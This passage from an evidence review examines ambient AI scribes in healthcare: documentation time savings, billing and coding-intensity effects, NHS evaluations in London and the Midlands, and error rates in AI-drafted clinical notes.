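Per eight scheduled hours, adopters saved 16.0 minutes on documentation (about 10%), and their total EHR time fell by 13.4 minutes (about 3%) relative to the controls' (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 17.7 minutes).

Mass General Brigham calls these time savings "daily reductions", which is accurate for a full day of appointments, but many academic clinicians have only a few such days a week. A clinician with 16 scheduled hours a week saves about 32 minutes on notes. *Administrative AI* (2026), a workshop report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), puts the saving at only about two hours per physician per year. At the rate Rotenstein and colleagues found, a physician would save that much in seven and a half clinic days.

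Total EHR time includes documentation, so if nothing else had changed, both would have fallen by 16 minutes. The gap of 2.6 minutes suggests that adopters spent slightly longer on other EHR tasks. In Becker's ASC Review's *AI scribes underdeliver on cutting down after hours charting*, Lisa Rotenstein says clinicians probably moved the time to messages, chart review and contact with colleagues. The scribes may also have added some of the time themselves, if AI-written notes take longer to read at the next visit. The study did not measure which tasks took longer, and the two confidence intervals overlap so much that the true gap may be zero.

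Other EHR work accounts for only 2.6 of the 16 minutes. The remaining 13.4 minutes are a fall in total EHR time. After-hours EHR time fell by just 3.1 minutes, with an interval from a fall of 6.8 to a rise of 0.5. That leaves about ten minutes saved during scheduled hours, when many doctors type while the patient talks. In TechTarget's *AI scribes deliver modest time savings, but still boost clinician experience*, Rotenstein similarly describes the benefit as being able to look at patients and listen to them without worrying about missing a detail. That could help explain why burnout scores improve more than would be expected from the time saved. But doctors may have spent some of those ten minutes reading drafts, which Epic's log largely fails to record.

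A small reduction in after-hours EHR time seems more likely than none, although the main estimate, a fall of 3.1 minutes, was not statistically significant. That is only about 1.5% of adopters' earlier after-hours EHR time. The fall became significant when the researchers left out either Mass General Brigham or UC Davis, and when they used a statistical method designed for staggered adoption. Among women, the fall was 6.2 minutes (1.3 to 11.1).

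In the unadjusted averages, total EHR time fell by 0.59 hours for adopters and 0.16 hours for non-adopters. The difference of about 26 minutes is twice the adjusted estimate.

### Does heavy use cause the larger savings?

Clinicians who used a scribe in at least half of their visits saved nearly three times as much documentation time as the other adopters:

| Change relative to non-adopters (95% confidence interval) | Scribe used in 50% or more of visits | Lower or unknown use |
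|---|---|---|
| Documentation, minutes per 8 scheduled hours | −27.3 (−31.6 to −23.1) | −9.8 (−12.3 to −7.4) |
| Total EHR time, minutes per 8 scheduled hours | −21.3 (−28.7 to −13.9) | −9.1 (−14.0 to −4.2) |
| After-hours EHR time, minutes per 8 scheduled hours | −5.5 (−12.0 to +0.9) | −1.9 (−6.0 to +2.3) |
| Visits per week | +1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) | +0.20 (−0.17 to 0.57) |

Only 577 adopters (32%) reached that level. This figure is probably too low, because some vendors could not supply usage data and the 452 clinicians with unknown use were counted as not being heavy users. Among clinicians with usage data, the share was 43%.

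Heavy users saved more time than the other adopters, but their higher starting point explains little of the difference. Before adoption, they spent 2.85 hours on notes per eight scheduled hours, compared with 2.61 for the other adopters. The other adopters saved about 6% of their documentation time. At that rate, heavy users would have saved 11 minutes, but they saved 27.

The share of visits recorded explains more of the difference between heavy and light users. If a scribe saves the same amount of time in every visit it records, a clinician who uses it in 75% of visits will save three times as much as one who uses it in 25%. Heavy users actually saved 2.8 times as much as light users. The two percentages are guesses, because the paper groups clinicians by range of use, but they show that heavy users need not save more time per recorded visit than their colleagues. Savings also increased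 with each step up through finer categories of use. However, the same pattern would appear if clinicians who found that the scribe suited them kept using it and the others gave it up.

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) has data on each encounter at Stanford's emergency department, so it gives better evidence on whether frequent users save more time per use. It analysed 10,344 encounters managed by 100 attending physicians, who used DAX Copilot in 18.2% of them. Scribe use was associated with 71.6 fewer seconds of on-shift documentation per encounter among frequent users and 64.2 fewer among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.51). Frequent users therefore did not seem to save more time per use. However, "frequent" meant only 18.2% of encounters or more, and the physicians decided when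 to use the scribe. They tended to choose younger and less urgent patients, and 30% of scribed encounters were by video, compared with 10% of the others. Physicians who rarely used the scribe may have picked the encounters that suited it best.

Heavy use therefore probably causes much of the larger saving, since a scribe can't save time on a note it doesn't draft. But pushing reluctant clinicians past 50% use may not save each of them 27 minutes. Heavy users' weekly visits fell by 0.4 during the study, while non-adopters' fell by 1.8 and the other adopters' by 2.1. Using a scribe may have helped heavy users keep their clinics full, but they also had the busiest clinics at the start, which gave them more reason to use one. Randomly offering some low users extra training would better test the effect of heavier use.

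### Why a simulation found 69% and an emergency department found 73 seconds

*Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026) reports a 69% reduction in documentation time. Nine primary care physicians in Toronto each held four consultations, two with an AI scribe and two without, in which members of the research team played the patients. Cameras recorded the room, the keyboard and the screen. Documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2% with one.

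"Documentation" here means typing, handwriting and pasting, and excludes the time physicians spent waiting for the draft, scrolling through it and reading it. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds, although this could be chance (P = 0.06). Documentation time fell by almost four minutes, but the whole encounter was only about one minute shorter (861 seconds instead of 923), and that difference could easily be chance too. Each consultation with the scribe came after one without it, so the physicians may also have become quicker with practice.

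In Stanford's emergency department, on-shift documentation time fell by 72.6 seconds per scribed encounter (63.8 to 81.4), or about 28% for a typical patient. Documentation time after the shift rose by 9.1 seconds (2.9 to 15.3), perhaps because physicians left some drafts to check later. Total EHR time fell by 56.6 seconds. Preiksaitis and colleagues calculate that a physician who used the scribe for all 20 patients in an eight-hour shift would save about 24 minutes. At the actual rate of use, the physician would use it for between three and four patients and save just over four minutes.

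Because the physicians chose which encounters to record, the researchers tested whether easier cases could explain the result. They shuffled the "scribe used" label at random among each physician's encounters 200 times and found an average effect close to zero. This isn't strong evidence against confounding, although the researchers take it as evidence. Shuffling also breaks any link between scribe use and easy patients, so the average would be near zero even if easy patients explained the whole result. A better check was the time spent on tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as entering orders. If the scribed patients had simply been easier, those tasks should have taken less time too, and mostly they didn't.

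The percentages from the three studies conflict much less than they seem to, because they have different denominators. Toronto's 69% applies to typing and similar tasks in consultations that all used a scribe. Stanford's 28% applies to encounters that physicians selected, and is equivalent to about 5% across all encounters in the analysis. The 10% at the five academic systems applies to all documentation by everyone who had access to a scribe, including documentation for visits they did not record.

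*Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health* (Bruce, 2026) describes a Jefferson Health study published in NEJM Catalyst in October 2026. Users closed charts up to 39% faster and cut their "pajama time" by up to 16.6%. These are the best results, so they don't show what an average clinician should expect.

Closing charts faster is also different from doing less work, since a chart can stay open for hours while nobody is writing in it. Pearlman, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, found that the median time to close an encounter fell by 29% among clinicians in a pilot, from 24.4 to 17.3 hours, while it rose slightly among controls. But the pilot group's median time-in-note fell by only half a minute per appointment, from 7.5 to 7.0 minutes, and even the adjusted saving of 15.9% is only about a minute. Closing charts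 sooner is still useful, because the doctor remembers the visit better and colleagues can read the note earlier.

The Jefferson result does agree with the five-system study by Rotenstein and colleagues on who benefits. At Jefferson, advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, saved 2.5 times as much time a day as physicians. In the five-system study, they saved 27.6 minutes of documentation time per eight scheduled hours, about twice as much as attending physicians. Primary care clinicians saved 26.9 minutes and surgical specialists 7.0. Resident physicians reportedly saved 94.4 minutes, but that figure comes from only 37 adopters and is a poor basis for a purchase.

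### Can $167 a month pay for a licence?

Weekly visits at the five systems fell from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among non-adopters. Because their visits fell less, adopters had 0.49 more visits a week than expected (0.17 to 0.81), or about one more every two weeks. None of the five systems required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe.

The researchers estimated revenue by multiplying the number of visits billed at each level by Medicare's national rate for 2025. Adoption was associated with an extra $167 per clinician per month (95% confidence interval $87 to $248), or about $2,000 a year. The estimate covers only visit fees at Medicare rates, and Rotenstein and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound.

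Vendors' charges vary, so a break-even price is more useful than a single estimate of profit. Across the whole confidence interval, a licence would pay for itself if it cost less than $87 a month and would not if it cost more than $248. Between those prices, the result is uncertain. Training, technical support and staff time for the extra visits would all lower the break-even price. The doctors' network Doximity offers US clinicians a free scribe, as Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025) note in *Policy brief*, but it has no direct connection to the EHR. If the vendor charges per clinician, light users cost as much as heavy users, although light users' visits did not clearly increase.

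*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), a separate analysis from UCSF, gives a higher figure. It compared 698 adopters with 867 other physicians over 1.2 million visits, measuring output in relative value units (RVUs), which Medicare uses to set the price of each service. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week (0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year or about $254 a month. The result does not independently confirm the five-system study, because UCSF supplied more of that study's adopters than any other site. UCSF physicians also chose when to use the scribe, and those who expected to gain may have adopted it first.

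The calculation changes if the software replaces a human scribe, because the fee or wage saved would help pay for the licence. The Wisconsin trial required this replacement for any participant who had a human scribe. Even at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, $167 buys only 23 hours of work. A health system that already pays for human scribes could save money even if the software brings in no extra revenue from visits. Most of the clinicians now getting ambient scribes probably never had a human one, so their employers wouldn't make that saving.

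### Better records or bigger bills?

Extra revenue can come from more visits or from a higher charge per visit. Under fee-for-service payment, US insurers pay for an office visit according to its level. The level, which goes up to 5, depends on the complexity of the medical decisions or the time spent. A fuller note can justify a higher level even when the care is the same. Holmgren and colleagues found 0.04 more RVUs per encounter (0.02 to 0.07) among adopters. UCSF's physicians averaged something like ten visits a week, so the increase per encounter would account for roughly 0.4 of the 1.81 extra RVUs, and additional visits would account for most of the rest.

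Reports from vendors and their customers describe larger changes. Dai and colleagues cite figures published by Abridge for Riverside Health in Virginia, where physicians' work RVUs rose 11% and diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage payments rose 14%. Under that program, the government pays private insurers a fixed amount per member, adjusted for how ill the member's records show them to be. Recording more of these diagnoses therefore raises the insurer's income, and the clinic gains only if its contract gives it a share. At Texas Oncology, documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per encounter.

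Longer-term billing data are harder to interpret. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examined claims from six large health systems that had announced the use of scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose by about 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 for established ones. Scribes were not yet common for much of this period, and the rules for choosing a billing level changed in 2021. The analysis has no comparison group, but Trilliant Health also reports that level 4 visits for established patients, one of the two highest levels, rose from 38.5% to 45.0% of visits at physician offices generally between 2018 and 2023. The six systems would probably have seen a similar rise even without scribes.

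Insurers estimate that hospitals' AI-enabled coding added $2.3 billion in spending over three years. According to the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA, 2026), an analysis for the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association attributed $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending to this coding. The association's report, *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, links the inpatient trend to AI through vendors' announcements and hospital surveys. This is weak evidence that AI caused the trend, and coding software for hospital stays differs from a scribe used in a clinic.

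One of the insurers' examples is still hard to dismiss. At hospitals with the fastest growth in diagnoses of anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, the rate rose from 3% to 15% between 2022 and early 2025, while transfusions rose only from 0.7% to 0.9%, according to a chart in Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*. Many women with anaemia don't need a transfusion, so the small rise in transfusions doesn't prove the diagnoses were false. These hospitals also started below the 5% rate at comparable hospitals, so they may have been recording too few cases. But catching up would explain a rise only to about 7%, the comparison group's final rate, not to 15%.

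Hospitals reply that patients really are sicker. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and simpler cases moving out of hospital. It calls insurers' allegations of upcoding (billing for more complexity than the patient had) unsubstantiated. The Wisconsin trial offers some evidence for better records. Its coders found that diagnoses and billing codes matched more closely in notes written with the scribe, which suggests the notes justified the bills better. The trial doesn't show whether the bills were higher, or whether every diagnosis in the note mattered to the patient's care.

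More accurate notes can raise costs. If doctors used to leave out real conditions, a complete note legitimately raises the bill, and insurers, employers and taxpayers pay more for the same care. Auditors could check how often the extra complexity is real by comparing recordings of visits with the signed notes and the bills, as Dai and colleagues propose, provided the vendor hasn't already deleted the audio.

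Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, and Aetna Better Health applies similar reviews. Holmgren and colleagues found no increase in denied claims, but their data end in April 2025, before Cigna's change, and a claim paid at a lower level is not a denied claim.

A small change in coding could produce or erase the whole financial gain. Trilliant Health puts the difference between neighbouring billing levels at $10 to $40 a visit. A clinician with 27 visits a week who billed one visit in twenty a level higher would bring in about $60 to $230 more a month. That revenue would be lost if an insurer moved the same visits back down.

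Caroline Pearson, who directs the Peterson institute, told Advisory Board (2026) that investors, insurers and providers agreed in private that "it's quite clear scribes are increasing coding intensity". Their agreement is some evidence, but she also told Axios that good data for 2025, when scribes became widespread, did not yet exist. The University of Minnesota's School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of scribes and health spending that should help. Health plans surveyed by the consultancy PwC already rank AI coding tools among their main cost pressures for 2027, according to DHInsights' *Ambient AI scribes are boosting provider revenue* (2026).

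Insurers can lower individual claims, and they can also cut the rates they pay for every visit when contracts come up for renewal. Those cuts would also affect clinics that never bought a scribe. Dai and colleagues expect small practices and clinics serving poor patients to be among the slowest to adopt, so they could miss the temporary gain in revenue and then be paid lower rates because other practices had gained.

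## The NHS evaluation across nine London sites

In England, the main hope for ambient scribes is that they will let the same staff see more patients. The government has proposed 40,000 extra NHS appointments a week and expects AI to help provide them. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes 17,452 encounters in which clinicians used TORTUS, a scribe from the British start-up Tortus AI, between May 2024 and April 2025. Its main findings are that appointments became 8.2% shorter and direct patient care rose by 23.5%.

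Observers timed only about 1,000 of those encounters. The headline figures come from 2,095 consultations by 104 clinicians at three acute hospitals, a community hospital and a general practice. About half of these consultations took place without the scribe. The remaining encounters took place in a mental health service, an emergency department, the London Ambulance Service and the same general practice, which counts as two of the nine sites. Ten clinicians at that practice account for 7,727 encounters, or 44% of the total. The large total shows that people could use the scribe in many settings, but it doesn't make the timing results more precise.

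### What the observers timed

An observer sat in the consulting room and pressed a button in an app whenever the clinician changed tasks. "Direct care" meant talking to, listening to or examining the patient without doing anything else, so a doctor who typed while listening was giving indirect care. Under this definition, a scribe that removes typing almost automatically increases the time recorded as direct care, even if the conversation stays the same.

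The median share of the session spent on direct care rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. That is 16.5 percentage points, or about 23.5% of the original share. The gain in minutes is smaller because the sessions also became shorter:

without the scribe: 70.0% of 18.4 minutes ≈ 12.9 minutes

with the scribe: 86.5% of 16.9 minutes ≈ 14.6 minutes

Patients got roughly 1.7 more minutes of undivided attention, an increase of about 14%. These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians, but they don't support the claim in Great Ormond Street Hospital's *GOSH-led trial of AI-scribe technology shows ‘transformative’ benefits for patients and clinicians* (2025) that clinicians could spend "nearly a quarter more time with patients".

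Cresswell and colleagues cite a 28% increase in direct care from two abstracts by the London team. They also give the same fall in session length, from 18.4 to 16.9 minutes, so the 28% describes this evaluation and not a second one. An earlier version of the full report from Great Ormond Street Hospital already gave 23.5%, so a late correction to the report doesn't explain the difference. The abstracts may have used a different subset of the data or averaged each clinician's percentage gain, but neither explanation is confirmed. Averaging gains gives more weight to clinicians who start low, since going from 40% to 60% is a 50% gain, while going from 80% to 90% is a gain of only 12.5%. The 23.5% is the safer figure because readers can recalculate it from the published medians.

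The 8.2% reduction compares the median of all sessions before the scribe with the median of all sessions after it. When the analysts compared each clinician's sessions with the same clinician's earlier ones, the average reduction was 5.9% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 9.6%), or about one minute. They also left out work done after the patient had gone, so a doctor who stopped typing during the appointment and corrected the draft afterwards would seem to have saved time. Clinicians reported finishing more of their notes by the end of the clinic, which suggests that they weren't simply postponing the work, but they finished letters no sooner than before.

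### What the before-and-after design leaves open

Comparing clinicians with themselves removes the effect of stable differences between them, such as how fast they type. The mix of new and follow-up appointments and the use of interpreters were similar in both phases. But every clinician worked first without the scribe and then with it. By the second phase, the clinicians had grown used to the observer, and both clinicians and observers knew which result the evaluators hoped to find. Patients in the second phase may also have had simpler problems.

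The participants were volunteers, and the timing analysis excluded those with fewer than nine observed consultations in either phase, which left 104 of the 120 clinicians who joined at these five sites. Anyone who gave up on the scribe early would be missing from the results. Each site kept one version of the product throughout its own study period, but sites that started later in the year received newer versions, better templates and more training. At one early site, 86% of the clinicians who answered were "detractors", meaning they gave a low score when asked whether they would recommend the scribe.

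None of this is likely to account for a rise of about 15 percentage points in direct care. The one-minute reduction in session length is much less certain, because it could have occurred if patients were slightly easier or clinicians hurried a little while being observed.

The hospital's announcement also mentions greater patient satisfaction, but the full report found no significant difference in overall satisfaction. Ratings were already high without the scribe, and only 27% of participants answered the survey in the scribe phase. Among the 122 clinicians who completed both surveys, the median task-load score fell from 5.83 to 5.08, but their satisfaction with the accuracy and completeness of the notes did not change significantly.

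The evaluation offers no better measure of note quality. In an earlier pilot with 11 clinicians, reviewers scored notes and letters and found no consistent improvement, but they disagreed so much that the team dropped the scoring. That pilot also found no change in consultation length, although direct care rose from 71% to 80%.

A study published in September 2026 is probably separate from the London evaluation, although it may look like the journal version. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) describes it as a before-and-after cohort study at several hospitals that assessed note quality as well as documentation time. The London evaluation also covered general practice and ambulance crews, and its team had stopped scoring notes. The study could still be a report of the hospital part of the London work, but its results shouldn't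 replace the London figures unless a link is confirmed.

### One more patient per shift in the emergency department

Saving clinicians time should increase the number of patients they see most easily in an emergency department, where someone is usually waiting. At St George's Hospital, 24 clinicians used TORTUS in 4,664 encounters. The average number of patients per clinician per shift rose from 9.10 to 10.36. Great Ormond Street Hospital reports this as a 13.4% increase, although the two averages give 13.8%. The time to complete the first note fell by about seven minutes.

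These figures come from the department's logs, not from observers, and there was no comparison group. How many patients a doctor sees depends on how many arrive, how ill they are and how many colleagues are on duty. If scribe users picked up the next patient sooner, their colleagues may have seen fewer. None of the three indicators the department chose measures the total number of patients it treated.

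The saving is far larger than the 73 seconds per scribed encounter at Stanford, where documentation during the shift already took only about four minutes. Measurement may explain part of the difference, since the time to complete a first note could include interruptions that Stanford's logs exclude.

York Health Economics Consortium used the St George's results to estimate the effect of giving the scribe to every emergency doctor in England. Its published totals imply about 7.8 patients per shift, which it rounds to eight, and the following calculations:

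minutes saved per shift ≈ 7.8 patients × 6 minutes ≈ 47

extra patients per shift ≈ 7.8 × 13.4% × 80% ≈ 0.84

The 80% is an assumption about how much of the saved time doctors can spend on new patients. The second calculation reduces the observed rise in patients per shift by a fifth, without using the minutes saved. The "one additional patient" therefore restates the before-and-after result, with the same possible biases, and isn't independent evidence that saving six minutes per patient would create that much capacity.

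The consortium then values each extra attendance at £323.47, the average cost of treating an emergency patient. With 11,055 full-time-equivalent doctors working 220 shifts a year, the extra capacity is worth £659 million a year. In a separate calculation, the saved documentation time is worth £177 million.

A doctor who is free to see another patient still needs a nurse, a cubicle, blood tests and scans, and some patients need a ward bed. Counting the full £323 as a gain assumes all of these are available. If patients are already waiting for beds, faster notes may only move the queue to another part of the hospital. The extra patients would also cost money to treat, so the £659 million estimates the value of additional care, not money the NHS could spend elsewhere. The listed inputs do not include the price of the software.

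HSJ's *A&E staff can see 13% more patients with AI, says study* reported that the scribe could save "nearly £1bn worth of staff time". The two annual figures add up to £836 million, but adding them counts many of the same minutes twice, as doctors' time and as the patients seen in that time. The projection of 9,259 extra attendances a day assumes that all 11,055 doctors work every day. If each worked 220 shifts a year, the average would be about 5,600. The consortium warns that the results come from a few clinicians at one hospital and may not apply elsewhere.

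Ambulance crews saved time but didn't see more patients. For patients taken to hospital, the combined time at the scene and after handover fell from 58.4 to 55.6 minutes, but the number of patients seen per shift also fell, by 0.7%. Only seven clinicians took part, so neither change is strong evidence. In the service's telephone hub, scribe users assessed 2.3 patients an hour and other staff 2.0, but the evaluation doesn't show whether the users were already faster before they had the scribe.

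### Attention and capacity in Singapore

In a smaller Singapore study, *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) measured the total time spent on each patient, including preparation and documentation immediately afterwards. They observed nine experienced users of Note Buddy, a scribe developed at Singapore General Hospital. Each clinician chose two similar clinic sessions within two weeks of each other and used the scribe in one. Four used it in the first session and five in the second, so practice and familiarity with the observer were less likely to favour the scribe than in London.

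The observers timed 169 consultations, 78 of them with the scribe:

| Average per patient | Without scribe | With scribe | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, minutes | 5.3 | 4.5 | −0.8 (−1.5 to −0.05) |
| Eye contact, share of consultation | 69.6% | 77.1% | +7.4 points (1.9 to 13.0) |
| Consultation, minutes | 11.5 | 10.9 | −0.7 (−2.6 to +1.1) |
| Total time, minutes | 13.7 | 13.2 | −0.6 (−2.6 to +1.4) |

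Documentation time was all the time the clinician spent interacting with the computer. With the scribe, this included waiting for the draft, editing it and copying it into the EHR. The reduction in documentation time was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant (P = 0.07) in a simpler analysis that ignored differences between clinicians. The evidence for more eye contact is stronger. Eight of the nine clinicians looked at their patients for a larger share of the consultation, although the average gain across all consultations was only about 24 seconds.

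The scribe freed some of clinicians' attention, but the study neither shows nor rules out that it gave them time for more patients. The interval for total time includes a saving of 2.6 minutes per patient, or almost a fifth. At the central estimate of 0.6 minutes, a doctor would have to see about 22 patients to save enough time for one more, and the observed sessions had between 8 and 15. With London's reduction of about one minute, a doctor would still need to see about 16, even if correcting notes afterwards took no longer, and someone would have to book the extra patient.

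*Ambient scribe in general practice*, a before-and-after study with outside observers, found a similar pattern. Documentation took 42.7 fewer seconds per consultation, but total consultation time did not change. Neither the patients nor the GPs noticed better communication. In Singapore, 27 of 39 surveyed patients agreed that the doctor had focused on them more, but nobody surveyed patients after consultations without the scribe. More attention may still be worth paying for if it makes the work less tiring or helps a doctor notice something, but it doesn't give a hospital extra appointments.

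### Where the time went in the Midlands

Clinicians in the Midlands pilot reported no material time savings overall, and none of the participants supported a full rollout of the integrated scribe at that stage. Interviews and observations by Cresswell and colleagues suggest several reasons. GPs already typed brief notes quickly during appointments, so the scribe could save them little time. Hospital clinicians generally wanted more detail, which gave a scribe more to do, but their letters varied widely between specialties.

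TORTUS ran alongside the EHR, and clinicians in the London evaluation repeatedly asked for closer integration. The Midlands pilot shows why integration may not help at first. The scribe there had to work with referral systems, document stores and discharge summaries as well as the EHR, and one manager expected it to take at least three months to set up, test and embed. People who had already used a stand-alone scribe generally preferred the stand-alone one, partly because they could change its templates themselves.

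Some of the work also moved to secretaries, who helped correct and rearrange the AI-written text. Measuring only the doctor's time would miss this work. One secretary thought there could be 50 types of referral form, so a scribe that drafts a good letter but can't fill in the forms would leave much of the referral work undone.

The study is better evidence about these obstacles than about time saved. The researchers had planned to compare times before and after the scribe's introduction, but participants couldn't give reliable estimates. Follow-up interviews took place only a few weeks into the pilot, too early to show whether the initial work would prove worthwhile. Cresswell and colleagues recommend short contracts, a limited number of licences and voluntary adoption while products are still changing.

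### Guidance and rollout

NHS England published national guidance on ambient scribes in April 2025, the month the London evaluation finished collecting data. Great Ormond Street Hospital says that lessons from its evaluation informed the guidance, but the results were not announced publicly until September. NHS England also required any scribe that summarises consultations to have class 1 medical device status, the lowest-risk class.

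The London team also developed NHS T.E.S.T., a framework that helps hospitals choose technology. Its requirements include cybersecurity, clinical safety and bias, and it scores benefits in 12 areas. To earn the highest certificate, a product needs compelling evidence from a randomised trial, a large study or a well-powered NHS pilot. A before-and-after evaluation could therefore qualify, despite the weaknesses of that design.

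By January 2026, NHS England had a registry of 19 suppliers, according to *AI-Powered Notes Could Restore Face-to-Face Time in Consultations, Experts Suggest*. National control is still incomplete. Managers in the Midlands described vendors approaching clinicians directly, sometimes offering free access, and several clinicians used tools they had acquired for private practice. *Ambient voice technology*, a position statement from the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, calls for consent, robust evaluation and strong data governance as adoption accelerates.

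Hospitals are moving beyond pilots. TORTUS became available across Great Ormond Street's outpatient clinics in October 2025, according to the hospital's *Implementing AI-Scribing into outpatient clinics to enhance care and reduce burnout* (2025). Horton (2026), in *Oracle rolls out clinical AI note-taking tool across NHS*, reports that Oracle made its own scribe available to all NHS organisations in February 2026 after pilots at three trusts, though this does not mean that they all use it.

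The national projections are largest for emergency departments, where the evidence is still thin. In *Ambient AI scribes in the ED*, Dole describes growing momentum behind NHS procurement and asks whether the evidence has caught up. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation*, a review from October 2026, still calls the evidence specific to these departments "comparatively limited". A stepped-wedge trial across several departments could test the St George's result during a rollout if it counted all the patients each department treated, not only those seen by scribe users.

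## Errors in draft notes: the UC Davis pilot

The London team gave up scoring notes because its reviewers disagreed too much. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler approach at the University of California, Davis, where physicians answered four questions about errors in their own drafts. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteers from seven specialties, about three quarters of them in family or internal medicine, used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes.

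Each physician was supposed to rate ten drafts on each of two days, which would have produced 620 ratings. Most rated fewer despite reminders, and together they rated 356 drafts, or 4.7% of all drafts. The physicians looked for omissions, hallucinations, "accidental inclusions" (things said in the visit that the draft got wrong or attributed to the wrong person) and bias that might lead to unfair treatment. They then rated the harm each error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

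| Error type | Drafts affected, of 356 | Rated 1 to 3 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 57 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 32 | 9 |
| Accidental inclusion | 33 (9.3%) | 28 | 5 |
| Bias | 4 (1.1%) | 2 | 2 |

Errors appeared in 114 drafts (32%), some of which had more than one, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. Omissions were the most common type, but 22% of hallucinations were serious, compared with 11% of omissions. That difference could be due to chance, because there were so few serious errors of either type.

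One draft reported the results of an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as those of an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan). The physician rated this 2. Another draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which was not the plan, and got a 4. One that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed got a 5.

The ratings depended on each physician's judgement. A false statement that a patient was on methadone got a 3, while one about diabetes got a 4. One physician gave a 0 to invented advice about substance abuse, even though the record would describe counselling that never took place. The published table combines 0 with "no concerns", so the error rates apparently leave out mistakes like this one.

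### What physicians changed

The vendor measured editing by counting the words physicians added, deleted or replaced and dividing by the length of the final note. The median was 9.0%, and half of the notes fell between 2.5% and 21.9%. Physicians left 14.9% of notes (143 of 960) unedited. Technical problems limited these data to 960 notes, 97% of them from family and internal medicine. In the Hawaii pilot described in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians reported making no edits to 21.1% of 494 notes.

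The amount of editing is a poor guide to the number of errors. Changing one word in a drug instruction, such as "continue" to "increase", can fix a serious mistake. The ear, nose and throat specialists at UC Davis found no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes for which the vendor had editing data. They may have been adding detail that their specialty expects, or rewriting the text in their own style.

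*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final notes from 200 encounters at the University of California, Irvine. Of 713 edits, 40% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms and 27% medications. Only 7% involved tone or how certain the note sounded. One draft gave the dose of Keppra, an epilepsy drug, as "one pump" twice a day, and the clinician changed it to 500 mg.

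Clinicians therefore correct clinical facts as well as wording. But every note in the sample had at least one edit, and the researchers did not check the final notes against recordings, so the study has no information about the errors clinicians missed.

### How many serious errors reached the record?

The UC Davis figures allow a rough estimate of how many serious errors physicians signed without changing a word:

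7,545 drafts × 5.3% ≈ 400 drafts with a serious error

400 × 14.9% ≈ 60 signed without any edits

The first line assumes that the 356 rated drafts were typical, but they were not a random sample. The number of notes per physician ranged from 10 to 809, while the physicians rated a median of 11 each, so the heaviest users accounted for a far larger share of the notes than of the ratings. Even with a random sample, 19 cases are few enough that the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.4% to 8.2%, or about 260 to 620 drafts.

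The second line assumes that physicians were equally likely to leave a draft unedited whether or not it had a serious error. If they read every draft carefully, they would have edited the bad ones, leaving mostly good ones unedited. Since 68% of rated drafts had no recorded error, all of the unedited 14.9% could have been fine, and the true number would then be close to zero.

It could also be much higher than 60. Physicians made some edits to the other 340 or so drafts with serious errors, but nobody knows whether those edits removed the errors. A physician might correct the spelling of a name and miss a wrong dose two lines below. The 5.3% may also be too low, because physicians rated the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit and could not report an omission if they had forgotten the omitted detail too.

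The share of serious errors that physicians miss matters most, but the pilot did not measure it. The 14.9% is only a proxy.

### Why published error rates disagree

Reported hallucination rates in medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. The lowest figure matches the rate Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes based on mock primary care consultations, with two doctors comparing each note with the transcript sentence by sentence. They found that 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) contained hallucinations and that the notes omitted 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%).

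These rates look far better than those at UC Davis, but they are rates per sentence. The average note had about 29 sentences. If hallucinations were spread at random among them:

share of notes with at least one hallucination = 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29 ≈ 35%

Hallucinations probably cluster in bad notes, so the share of notes with at least one would be lower than if they were spread evenly. It could still easily exceed the 11.5% at UC Davis. The omission rate equals 3.8 missing sentences per note, of which about 0.6 could have affected diagnosis or treatment. The rate is small partly because its denominator includes the many transcript sentences that nobody would want in a note.

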